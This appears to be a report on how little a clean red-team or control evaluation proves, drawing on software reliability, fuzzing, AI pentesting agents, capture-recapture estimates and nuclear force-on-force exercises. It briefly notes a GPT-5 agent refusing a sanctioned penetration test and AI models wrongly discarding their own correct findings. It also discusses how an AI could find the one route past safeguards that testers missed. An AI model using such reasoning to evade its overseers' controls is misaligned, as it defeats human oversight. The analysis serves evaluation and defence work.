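| Topic | What the developer reports | The five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The harm, the threat it represents, and whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive | Adaptive attacks on an AI agent's safeguards |
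| Count | The unit that counts as a trial, the number of independent trials, and the number of successes | Campaigns; 5; 0 |
| Dependence | Repeated samples per prompt, the correlation between related attempts, and the effective sample size | 100 attempts per team; correlation unknown |
| Upper bound | The exact 95% bound, and a second bound that allows for correlation | 45% of campaigns |
| Power | The smallest effect that the test was designed to detect, chosen beforehand, and the chance of detecting it | 95% chance of at least one success if 45% of campaigns succeed |
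| Discrimination | q1, measured on a named positive control, and q0, or at least a limit on it | Unknown |
| Strength | The likelihood ratio, and the threshold with the costs and prior odds behind it | Impossible to calculate without q1 and q0 |
| Generalisation | How far the test inputs differ from real ones, and how results change with rewording and with new families of attack | Unknown |
| Claim | The strongest claim the design supports, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test | Probably fewer than 45% of similar campaigns would succeed |

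Most of this takes no new experiments, but developers have left out even the basic counts. In nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses were harmful. That share is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts that produced harm.

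Kaur lists several limits. The mathematics is elementary and dates from at least 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, since developers have published few real ones. The eight test suites do not all measure the same thing. Evaluators have to estimate both q1 and q0, and q0 is harder because estimating it requires a system known to be safe. The campaign success rates in the examples are illustrations, not measurements from real red teams. The figures for rare harms assume roughly independent trials, and Kaur says that an adaptive attack method that finds rare harms more efficiently would change these figures.

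### Extreme reliability

Engineers met the same problem earlier with software that could kill people by accident. US guidance for civil aircraft equipment called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software met such a requirement before it went into use.

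They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, that the test conditions match real use, and that the observer starts with no knowledge of the rate. If the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After any period without failure, the software therefore has an even chance of running as long again without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If the formula is applied to attempts instead of hours, there is an even chance that the five teams' next 500 independent attempts would also all fail, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the next million would.

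An observer with a more favourable starting belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but is willing to test for only 1,000 hours. That person essentially has to believe before testing that the system is that reliable.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the difficulty, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In test data from one command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule this out only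 with another long run. Developers of a control evaluation face the same problem after each change to the safeguards, because the earlier attacks failed against a different system.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice, formal proofs and past projects. Combining this evidence with test results helped, but not enough. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be so reliable. For example, under draft British nuclear guidance, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. This limit leads designers to add separate safety mechanisms.

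Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still held this view in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, but said readers were wrong to credit them with a fixed numerical limit. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing people can afford. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The main doubts were then whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software checking the results recognised every failure. AI developers can similarly run millions of simulated attacks, but then have to justify both the simulation and the scoring.

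### Estimating what a search has missed

Software testers can learn more from a clean result by recording what else happened during the test. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the software on each one and checks for crashes. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how long to run the fuzzer if it found nothing, and the company said its researchers decided mostly by experience.

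Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, developed it while breaking German naval ciphers. In software testing, a "species" can be a branch of the program's code. If n inputs have reached f₁ branches exactly once each, the estimate is

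chance that the next input does something new ≈ f₁ / n

For example, if 50 branches have each been reached by only one of 100,000 inputs, the next input has about a 0.05% chance of doing something new. Triggering an undiscovered bug would count as something new, so the chance of that, which testers call the residual risk, should be no higher.

The estimate can be much too high because a single run can reach many new branches together, and the formula counts each one separately. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first input reaches 23 branches and the estimated "probability" is 23. Instead of counting branches, Lee and Böhme count the runs that reached something unique. On eight real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth. It also kept testers from running the fuzzer long after the risk had dropped to an acceptable level.

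An estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The basic method assumes that the chance of each kind of behaviour stays constant, but many modern fuzzers learn from earlier inputs and get better at finding bugs as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimates were substantially too low for such fuzzers. A tester who relied on them might stop a search that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

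Evaluators could try the same method on a red team by recording which weaknesses each attempt exposes, including minor ones that do no harm. If 40 weaknesses turned up exactly once in 500 attempts, the next attempt would have about an 8% chance of revealing a new one. This would suggest the search was far from complete, even though no attack had succeeded. But red teams, like fuzzers, learn as they go, so the estimate could be too low. Böhme adds that the estimate covers only flaws the testers can recognise and their methods can reach. It applies to attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the testers' own.

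Failed attacks on language models also differ in how close they came to succeeding. A model that refuses a request once may comply if asked a thousand times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt. They took the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test, fitted a curve to their probabilities, and extended the curve to predict the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider comparison, 34% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low. The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers do not adapt.

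### Adversaries who choose their attack

As with Irvine's hidden back door, a low average success rate does not limit an adversary who finds the weakest point. Suppose there are 1,000 routes past the safeguards, of which one always works and the others never do. An attempt along a random route succeeds 0.1% of the time, so there is a 61% chance that 500 such attempts all fail. An AI that works out which route is open will succeed every time. The 0.6% bound from the rule of three holds for the average success rate, but not for this AI.

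Counting each campaign as one trial deals with part of the problem, because the red team, like an adversary, searches for the weakest point. The 45% bound is much looser than 0.6%, but it applies to a more relevant adversary, one with the same knowledge and time as the red teams that searches about as well. Evaluators would need 299 clean, independent campaigns to lower the bound to 1%. Even then, it would not cover an AI that is better at finding attacks than the red teams or knows something they don't.

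Defenders are at a disadvantage even when the attacker searches at random. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson (2001) imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. The defender tests for ten million hours a year, 10,000 times as much. Anderson calculates that the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding the one the attacker found. His assumptions actually give about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes his argument stronger.

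Anderson mentions some factors that can reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as much testing, though still far less than the defender. A single repair, such as a better compiler, may remove a whole class of bugs. Designers can also build a security kernel small enough for defenders to find all its bugs. The argument assumes that testers usually find different bugs. If some bugs are much easier to find than others, the attacker will probably find one of the easy ones, and the defender is more likely to have already found it.

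## Experiments with many testers on one target

To interpret a test that found no flaws, evaluators need to know how often testers miss flaws. They can estimate this by having several testers examine the same system and checking which flaws each one missed that others found. This method underestimates how often testers miss flaws, because it leaves out the ones that everyone missed.

### Ten professionals on a university network

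For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten cybersecurity professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. The researchers planted nothing on the networks for them to find. They gave each professional an ordinary student account and four days of access, and asked for at least ten hours of work.

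Together, the professionals found 49 distinct flaws. Each found between 3 and 13, with an average of 6.9, or about 14% of the group's total. The most productive professional found about 27%.

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine without a password, and six found a weakness in a server's remote-management page. These two flaws account for 14 of the 69 valid reports, which leaves 55 for the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws were found by only one person. On average, each professional found about four flaws that the other nine missed, and an eleventh would probably have added several more.

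Some misses had little to do with skill. One of the strongest professionals noted that a directory server was worth investigating later but never went back to it. Other participants reported a flaw there.

Still, every professional found at least one critical flaw, so hiring any one of them would have shown the university that an attacker could get in. The 14% figure matters more for a system with few flaws left. Suppose a system has a single flaw that only one of the ten professionals would find. If the system's owner hires five of the ten at random, there is a 50% chance that all five miss the flaw. Five clean reports would then only halve the odds that the system is unsafe, even if testers never report a flaw in a safe system.

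That calculation could be wrong in either direction. Testers facing a system with one flaw would not spend hours exploiting and reporting others, and most penetration tests last one or two weeks. But flaws that survive several rounds of testing and repair are probably harder to find than most flaws on a large university network. The university's staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals received the same fee whatever they found, whereas criminals make money only if they break in.

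### AI agents on the same network

Lin and colleagues gave the same task to several AI agents using models from 2025. One was their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs a team of sub-agents. The better of the two versions they tested used several supervising models in turn and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. It found nine valid flaws and came second overall, behind one of the professionals, on a score that combined the difficulty and severity of the flaws found.

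The researchers also ran one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, inside five different agents:

| Agent running GPT-5 | Reports | Valid flaws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | 0 (stalled early) | 0 | None |
| MAPTA | 0 (refused the task) | 0 | None |

The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, and every professional found a critical flaw in the network. An evaluator who had tried GPT-5 only in Incalmo or MAPTA would have found no flaws. Codex found something but stopped in under 20 minutes.

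Cybench, a standard benchmark of hacking puzzles, would not have predicted these differences. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% when run in CyAgent. Positive controls much simpler than the real weaknesses could mislead evaluators in the same way.

People and agents also missed different things. One old management server used such outdated encryption that modern browsers would not open its page. All ten professionals missed its flaw, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a command-line tool that skipped the browser's check. But ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed the Windows machine that eight of the professionals had found.

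The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With the hints, it found each flaw at least once. ARTEMIS could therefore exploit these flaws, and had only failed to find them on its own.

### Twenty-four model setups on one codebase

Newer models find more flaws but still miss many. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of AI model and agent software on the same codebase, a system that companies use to route requests to language models. The models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each combination searched the codebase twice for flaws that nobody had published.

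The 48 runs found 265 distinct security flaws, and the average run found about 26% of them. The most productive model, GLM-5.3, found 60% over its two runs. One flaw in seven was found by only one model.

Running the same model again also uncovered new flaws. On average, one run found between 68% and 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs, depending on the model. Instructions made a larger difference for some models. GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 flaws with a minimal prompt and 71.5 when the prompt also listed types of vulnerability and gave advice on avoiding false alarms. The same change raised GPT-5.5's average only from 80 to 86.5. If a red team of AI models finds nothing, evaluators should therefore check whether another run or a better prompt changes the result.

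Even combined, the 48 runs missed 65 of the confirmed findings on Galea Curmi and Wilde's full list, which includes ordinary bugs as well as security flaws.

The models also discarded reports of real flaws. Each model reviewed its own reports and dropped those it judged mistaken. Galea Curmi and Wilde had 1,232 of the rejected reports rechecked, and 680 were correct, though many of these duplicated flaws that the model had reported elsewhere. In a control evaluation, a judge who wrongly dismisses successful attacks could likewise make it appear that none succeeded.

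### Code reviewers and their instructions

Researchers can measure misses more directly when they know beforehand which flaws are present. In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

Code reviewers can find many more vulnerabilities when they are told to look for security problems. *Less is More* (2022) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities. One was found by 3% of the developers who received no instructions about security and 46% of those who did, and the other by 21% and 62%. Even with instructions, more than half of the developers missed the harder vulnerability. One developer who had not been told to look for security problems said they had focused on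 the code's structure and readability. A red team that expects one kind of attack may overlook another for the same reason.

### Four methods on a medical records system

Testers who use the same method may also miss the same vulnerabilities. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, 2022) tried four methods on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code that is used in many countries.

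| Method | How it works | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other method found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | People follow written test cases | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Exploratory manual testing | People improvise attacks | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Dynamic scanning | Tools send malformed inputs to the running program | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Static scanning | Tools search the source code for risky patterns | 823 | 142 | 822 |

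The methods found 1,033 distinct flaws, 97% of which were each found by only one method. Only one flaw appeared in all four sets of results, and it was also the only flaw that static scanning shared with any other method.

If the developers had used only static scanning and fixed everything it found, 210 of the flaws known to Elder and colleagues would have remained, including 187 of the more severe ones. A second scan with the same tools would have found nothing.

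Static scanning's advantage is smaller than the raw counts suggest. Most of its findings were minor, and it could report the same risky pattern at hundreds of places in the code. The exploratory testers were 62 students, most with little security experience, who each worked for three hours. Experts might have found a different mix of flaws. Elder and colleagues also tested only one system, so the proportions may not hold for other systems.

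More recent comparisons of tools found more overlap, but also flaws that every tool missed. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), nine scanners searched web applications for 194 exposed passwords and other credentials. All nine missed 27 of them, which only manual analysis had revealed. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), by the security company Snyk, compared seven setups on 108 known vulnerabilities. Snyk's static scanner found 89, and adding an AI reviewer based on Claude Opus 5 raised the total to 101. The other five setups added nothing, so seven vulnerabilities escaped all of them. Snyk has an interest in its scanner doing well, but not obviously in the other setups adding nothing. Clean reports from those five setups would have been no evidence that the last seven vulnerabilities were absent.

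### The overlap estimate

When nobody knows how many flaws a system has, the overlap between the flaws two testers find gives a rough estimate. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of frogs in a pond. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see how many frogs in a second catch are marked. Software engineers were applying the method to design reviews by 1993. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested trying it on security flaws by commissioning at least three independent penetration tests of the same target.

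Suppose one tester finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, and 2 of these are the same. The second tester has found 2 of the first tester's 10 flaws, or 20%. If the second tester also found 20% of all the flaws, then 8 is 20% of the total, and the total is 40:

total ≈ (first tester's finds × second tester's finds) / shared finds = 10 × 8 / 2 = 40

The testers have found 16 different flaws between them, so about 24 remain. With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. The estimated total would be 80 if the testers had found one flaw in common, and 27 if they had found three. Geer recommends a corrected formula that adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, which here gives a total of 11 × 9 / 3 − 1 = 32.

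The method assumes that the testers work independently, that the system does not change between tests, that somebody can recognise when two reports describe the same flaw, and that every flaw is equally easy to find.

That last assumption is rarely true of security flaws. Both testers tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, suppose a system has 10 easy flaws, each of which a tester has an 80% chance of finding, and 90 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. Each tester will find about ten flaws, and six or seven of them will be flaws the other tester also found. The formula then gives an estimate of about 15 flaws, when the system has 100.

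The estimate is too high if the testers look for different kinds of flaws. On OpenMRS, exploratory testing found 185 flaws and static scanning found 823, with one in common, so the basic formula gives a total of more than 150,000. Failing to match two reports of the same flaw also inflates the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that ecologists have the same problem when they identify animals by their DNA, because a laboratory error can create a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again.

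Both kinds of error appear in Lin and colleagues' data. Two of the professionals found eight and seven flaws, and their report titles suggest that three were the same. The corrected formula gives an estimated total of 17, although the whole group found 49. The two who found 13 flaws each seem to have had none in common, and for them the formula gives 195.

One remedy Geer describes is to sort the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. This works only if some flaws in every group are found by more than one tester. That is unlikely for the hardest flaws, which matter most after a clean result.

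### Repeated rounds and clean results

Geer also describes a method for repeated searches, which suits the cycle of attack and repair in a control evaluation. Biologists hunt frogs for a fixed time, remove the ones they catch, and hunt again for the same time. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs that are left, the fall in the catch shows how many there were at the start:

total ≈ (first catch)² / (first catch − second catch)

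Suppose a red team finds eight weaknesses in the first round. The blue team repairs them, and the red team finds four more in a second round of the same length. The formula gives 64 / 4 = 16 weaknesses at the start, so four remain after the second set of repairs.

If the second round finds nothing, the formula gives a total of eight, which implies that none remain. But this follows only if any remaining weaknesses are as easy to find as the first eight, and the first round may have removed the easy ones.

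The overlap estimate is useless if two testers have both found nothing since testing began. The basic formula gives 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. The corrected formula gives 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0 flaws, and would give the same result if neither tester had looked for any. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) similarly concludes that if a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds no vulnerabilities, it is unclear how many remain. The method in *STADS* can put an upper bound on the chance that the fuzzer's next input reveals a vulnerability, but this is a different quantity from the number remaining.

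Evaluators can avoid this problem by using positive controls, which ensure that there is something to find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions research that used them on security testers. Two red teams could also apply the overlap estimate to the minor weaknesses they noticed. If each team listed 20 and two were on both lists, the basic formula would give an estimate of about 200 minor weaknesses, of which the teams had found 38.

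## Mock attacks on nuclear sites and airports

Nuclear regulators have much less evidence than Lin and colleagues, who could compare what ten testers missed on the same network. The US regulator runs only one or two mock assaults at each power plant every three years. These force-on-force exercises began in 1991, and their history shows how much a successful defense depends on the strength of the attackers and on what the guards knew beforehand.

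### How a force-on-force exercise works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants, and the companies that run the plants provide the guards. The NRC also sets the design basis threat, which specifies the number, training, weapons and tactics of hypothetical attackers, and keeps the details secret.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes an inspection in two phases. In the first phase, inspectors tour the site, study the guards' plans and play out attacks on a model of the plant. Serving members of US Special Operations Command help them write attack scenarios that test weak points in the defence.

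The mock attackers turn each scenario into a detailed mission and rehearse it. According to an NRC background paper, they share the mission with the operator, whose staff have to prepare the simulations and write instructions for the controllers who supervise the exercise. The operator can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The exercise is a fair test only if these staff keep the plan from the guards.

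In the second phase, about two weeks later, the attackers try to reach a target set and simulate destroying it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. A second guard force stays out of the exercise to protect the plant from real attackers. The company that runs the plant needs advance notice to assemble this second force, so the guards in the exercise know roughly when to expect an attack.

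The NRC has sorted the outcomes into four categories:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the chosen target set |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers simulated destroying part of it |
| Ineffective | The attackers simulated destroying or disabling every part of the target set |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong, such as a serious mistake by the controllers, and nobody could tell who would have won |

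### What a pass covers

An effective exercise shows that guards who expected an attack stopped one specified attacker from destroying one target set. Whether they could also stop real terrorists depends on how closely those terrorists resemble the attacker in the design basis threat.

The NRC has based that threat partly on what private guards could be expected to stop, not only on what terrorists could do. It revised the threat in April 2003, and *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says the commission described the new version as the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against under existing law. Federal law at the time generally barred the guards from using automatic weapons, which terrorists were likely to have. A realistic attack could therefore exceed the threat the NRC had defined.

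The NRC has also tended to add types of attack to the design basis threat after they happened. It issued the first version in 1977 and added vehicle bombs in 1993, after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and a vehicle got into the grounds of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

On 11 September 2001, hijackers used airliners as missiles. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, calls this a previously unforeseen threat to nuclear plants. Until then, security planners had worried mostly about vehicle bombs and armed ground assaults. Lyman, who works for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that al-Qaeda had considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York that day but decided against it, partly because it wrongly believed that the airspace around the plant was protected.

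The exercises never covered attacks by aircraft, so a plant whose guards had won every one would still have had no evidence that it could survive such an attack. Nor would such an attack have refuted the exercise results. The exercises still leave out aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reports that when the NRC revised the threat in 2003, it indicated that private guards could not reasonably be expected to stop attacks from the air. It may be sensible to leave air defence to the government, but people who hear that a plant has passed its test need to know that the test did not cover it.

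### Nearly half the plants failed

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 nuclear plants then operating. At 27 of them (47%), the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. These figures come from Lyman, and an NRC press release (1998) confirms that 11 sites were still untested.

The plants performed this poorly even though the tests favoured them. GAO reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations that the NRC carried out between 1991 and 2001, each of which could include several exercises. Operators had up to 12 months' notice. An NRC official told GAO that in 52 of the first 55 evaluations, the plant used more guards than its security plan required, on average 80% more. The operator did not have to keep the extra guards after the evaluation.

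The attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other companies and plant managers, none of whom had training in terrorist tactics. Some also had an interest in the plant winning. Both sides generally carried rubber guns, and in one exercise the controllers could not tell when anyone had fired or whether the shot had hit.

The NRC's mock attackers also never used some of the abilities in the design basis threat, which the guards were supposed to be able to defeat. The official who had run the programme told GAO that if they had, the guards would have lost so often that the programme might not have survived.

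GAO found that extra preparation helped. The attackers won at least one exercise in 22% of the 45 evaluations whose reports mentioned extra guards, training or barriers, and in 54% of the other 35. The comparison is rough, because the reports often omitted extra guards and the operators who prepared most may have had better security anyway. But it suggests that many sites passed with defences they did not have on an ordinary day.

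By GAO's figures, 29 of 80 evaluations (36%) were failures. If Lyman counted his 27 failures by 1998 in the same way, only 2 of the 23 later evaluations failed. Such a sudden improvement seems unlikely, particularly because the NRC banned extra guards and barriers in November 2000. The two sources probably define failure differently.

### Better defences or easier tests?

In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, 1 was marginal and 2 were ineffective. It cancelled three more, two of them because of bad weather. From 2018 to 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

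The older figures count plants and the newer ones count exercises, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The 33 exercises took place at 18 sites, including one that makes nuclear fuel. If the two ineffective exercises were at different sites, 11% of the sites failed. With so few sites, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 35%, which is still below the 47% of the 1990s.

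Better defences probably account for much of the fall. After 2001 the NRC ordered plants to strengthen their guard forces and barriers. It also made the test harder. It enlarged the design basis threat in 2003 and relaunched the exercises in 2004. It now supplies laser equipment, and the attackers come from standing teams that the NRC and military advisers oversee. A chapter heading in GAO's 2006 report *Nuclear Power Plants* describes the exercises as "significantly improved", and even Lyman, a persistent critic of the NRC, thinks the plants' performance has improved significantly since the 1990s.

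In 2014 the NRC also gave plants fewer chances to fail by reducing the number of exercises it ran at each one from three to two. If a plant had a 20% chance of losing any one exercise, it would have a 49% chance of losing at least one out of three, but only a 36% chance of losing at least one out of two. The number of plants that lost an exercise could therefore drop by about a quarter without any improvement in security. The reduction does not affect the share of exercises lost, which was 6% in 2025.

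The attackers are also not fully independent of the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one of the two teams, and two power companies manage the other. This does not mean that the teams hold back, but outsiders cannot check, because the scenarios are secret and the NRC has not published results for a positive control, such as a plant with a known gap in its defences. Without such results, nobody outside the NRC can work out how much of the fall is due to better security.

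The NRC's background paper says that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not easily have spotted from security plans and other documents, even at plants that have been through several earlier rounds. But whenever a plant lost an exercise between 2018 and 2025, the NRC rated the finding "Green", its lowest level of significance.

### How guards at Y-12 won all four scenarios

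The US Department of Energy runs exercises at its own nuclear sites. GAO's 2003 report compared the NRC's programme unfavourably with the department's, which tested its sites every year, trained its mock attackers in offensive tactics and used the full design basis threat. But a few months before GAO published the report, guards at one of the department's sites had won an exercise after some of them saw the attack plans.

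The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Live tests there cost between $50,000 and $85,000 each, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only a few of them live. Before a test on 26 June 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios, but the guards won all four. The site manager became suspicious, started an inquiry and then asked the Department of Energy's inspector general for help.

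The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two guards due to take part in the test had watched computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. They denied that this had affected their actions. But when the investigators watched the same simulations, they found that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. After the first attack, word of the order of the remaining targets also spread among the lower-ranking guards. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and that nobody should rely on them.

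Guards who know where the attackers are going can win even with weak defences, so a win is hardly any evidence that the defences are strong. The manager had reason to doubt the result only because the simulations had predicted a different one. If they had predicted four wins, the result would have looked normal despite the leak. Evaluators who record their expected result before a test have a similar chance of noticing when something has gone wrong.

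The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that leaks had occurred at Oak Ridge since the mid-1980s, under a series of security contractors. Managers had told guards the attackers' target, which building and wall they would choose, and whether they would create a diversion. Before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, the guards reportedly had this information three weeks in advance and made special plans.

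The guards described other tricks as well:

- A guard would follow the mock attackers as they toured the site before an exercise, to see what interested them.
- Guards parked trucks where they would provide cover.
- Managers replaced less prepared guards with the best ones, or kept six or seven extra guards armed and ready.
- Some guards disabled the sensors that registered laser hits, by taking out the batteries or by covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

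The inspector general called this testimony "credible and compelling" but found no documents to support or refute it. Two employees of the contractor, Wackenhut Services, denied leaking anything. They said Wackenhut trained its guards to defend the site's most vulnerable areas, which were also the ones the tests targeted, so a guard might mistake ordinary training for a leak. Wackenhut both helped plan the tests and supplied the defenders, and the inspector general recommended that the department reconsider this arrangement.

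### Three protesters reach the uranium building

Early on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences at Y-12 and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the building and beat on the wall with a hammer. Oak Ridge Today (2012) names them as Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli.

The alarms worked, but the guards did not respond properly. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera but missed the protesters, who were in the picture. A fixed camera covering the area had been broken for about six months. Officers who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the scene told investigators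 he did not notice the protesters until they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered".

Senior officials had considered Y-12 one of the best sites of its kind. Quarterly reports on its security were positive, but they relied on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012 a department assessment had found that the site's systems were very likely to detect intruders. The alarms did go off, but the assessors had looked only at the alarm system and had not tested whether anyone would respond properly.

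The protesters were much weaker than the attackers in any plausible design basis threat. A force-on-force exercise might still have failed to reveal the problem, because guards who expect an attack are less likely to ignore an alarm. The guards at Y-12 were used to false alarms and to maintenance workers arriving unannounced in the dark.

A month later, the department sent inspectors to test the guards. Two days after the inspection began, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard's patrol vehicle. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012), headquarters had sent the company that ran Y-12 the test and its answers to check for accuracy. That company forwarded the test to the security contractor, whose supervisors handed it out as a training aid.

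The supervisors said they had not realised it was a test, although it was clearly marked as one. The inspector general did not believe them. One officer had warned colleagues by email that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have the questions "in hand during an audit". The contractor was involved because federal officials often knew too little about the guards' work to check the questions themselves.

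### From running exercises to watching them

The NRC has decided to give plant operators a larger part in their own tests. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated 2 April, its commissioners kept one NRC-run exercise per plant for the three-year cycle that ends in 2028. After that, the operator will run a single exercise and the NRC will only observe. NRC staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for the change.

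In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff proposed running two exercises per inspection because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack. The commissioners chose a different approach, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports. It was much closer to the Nuclear Energy Institute's July 2025 recommendation to abolish NRC-run exercises and let operators lead them.

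The memorandum gives only general reasons for the overhaul, citing feedback from stakeholders and a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to reform and reduce unnecessary burdens. It does not explain why watching an operator's exercise would reveal as much as running one. The commissioners did say that the NRC should promptly adjust its oversight if plants' performance declined significantly.

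The staff paper gives fuller arguments for some related changes, which the commissioners approved. Operators can now help write the scenarios for NRC-run exercises, subject to the NRC's approval. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, and will no longer treat a defeat as a violation in itself. The staff thought the labels had led operators to treat exercises as contests and argue about the scenarios. They also noted that pauses and simulated weapons can distort the outcome. An operator may be more willing to try defending against an attack it expects to succeed if the exercise has no pass mark.

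This argument is good if an exercise is meant to find and fix weaknesses, but the changes weaken the evidence if it is meant to show that a plant is secure. The NRC's background paper lists three precautions against conflicts of interest in exercises the NRC runs: independent attackers, standardised laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios written by the NRC. None of these applies when the NRC observes an operator's exercise. An operator that plans the attack and supplies the attackers can win either because its defences are strong or because the attack was weak. AI developers who test their own safeguards have the same conflict of interest.

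The staff also told the commissioners that they plan to limit how many features of the design basis threat a scenario can combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. They will also stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow unguarded openings, and will check for those weaknesses in other inspections. The staff warned that this could create a "perception" that exercises do not test the full threat, and the exercises will in fact no longer test the dropped tactics.

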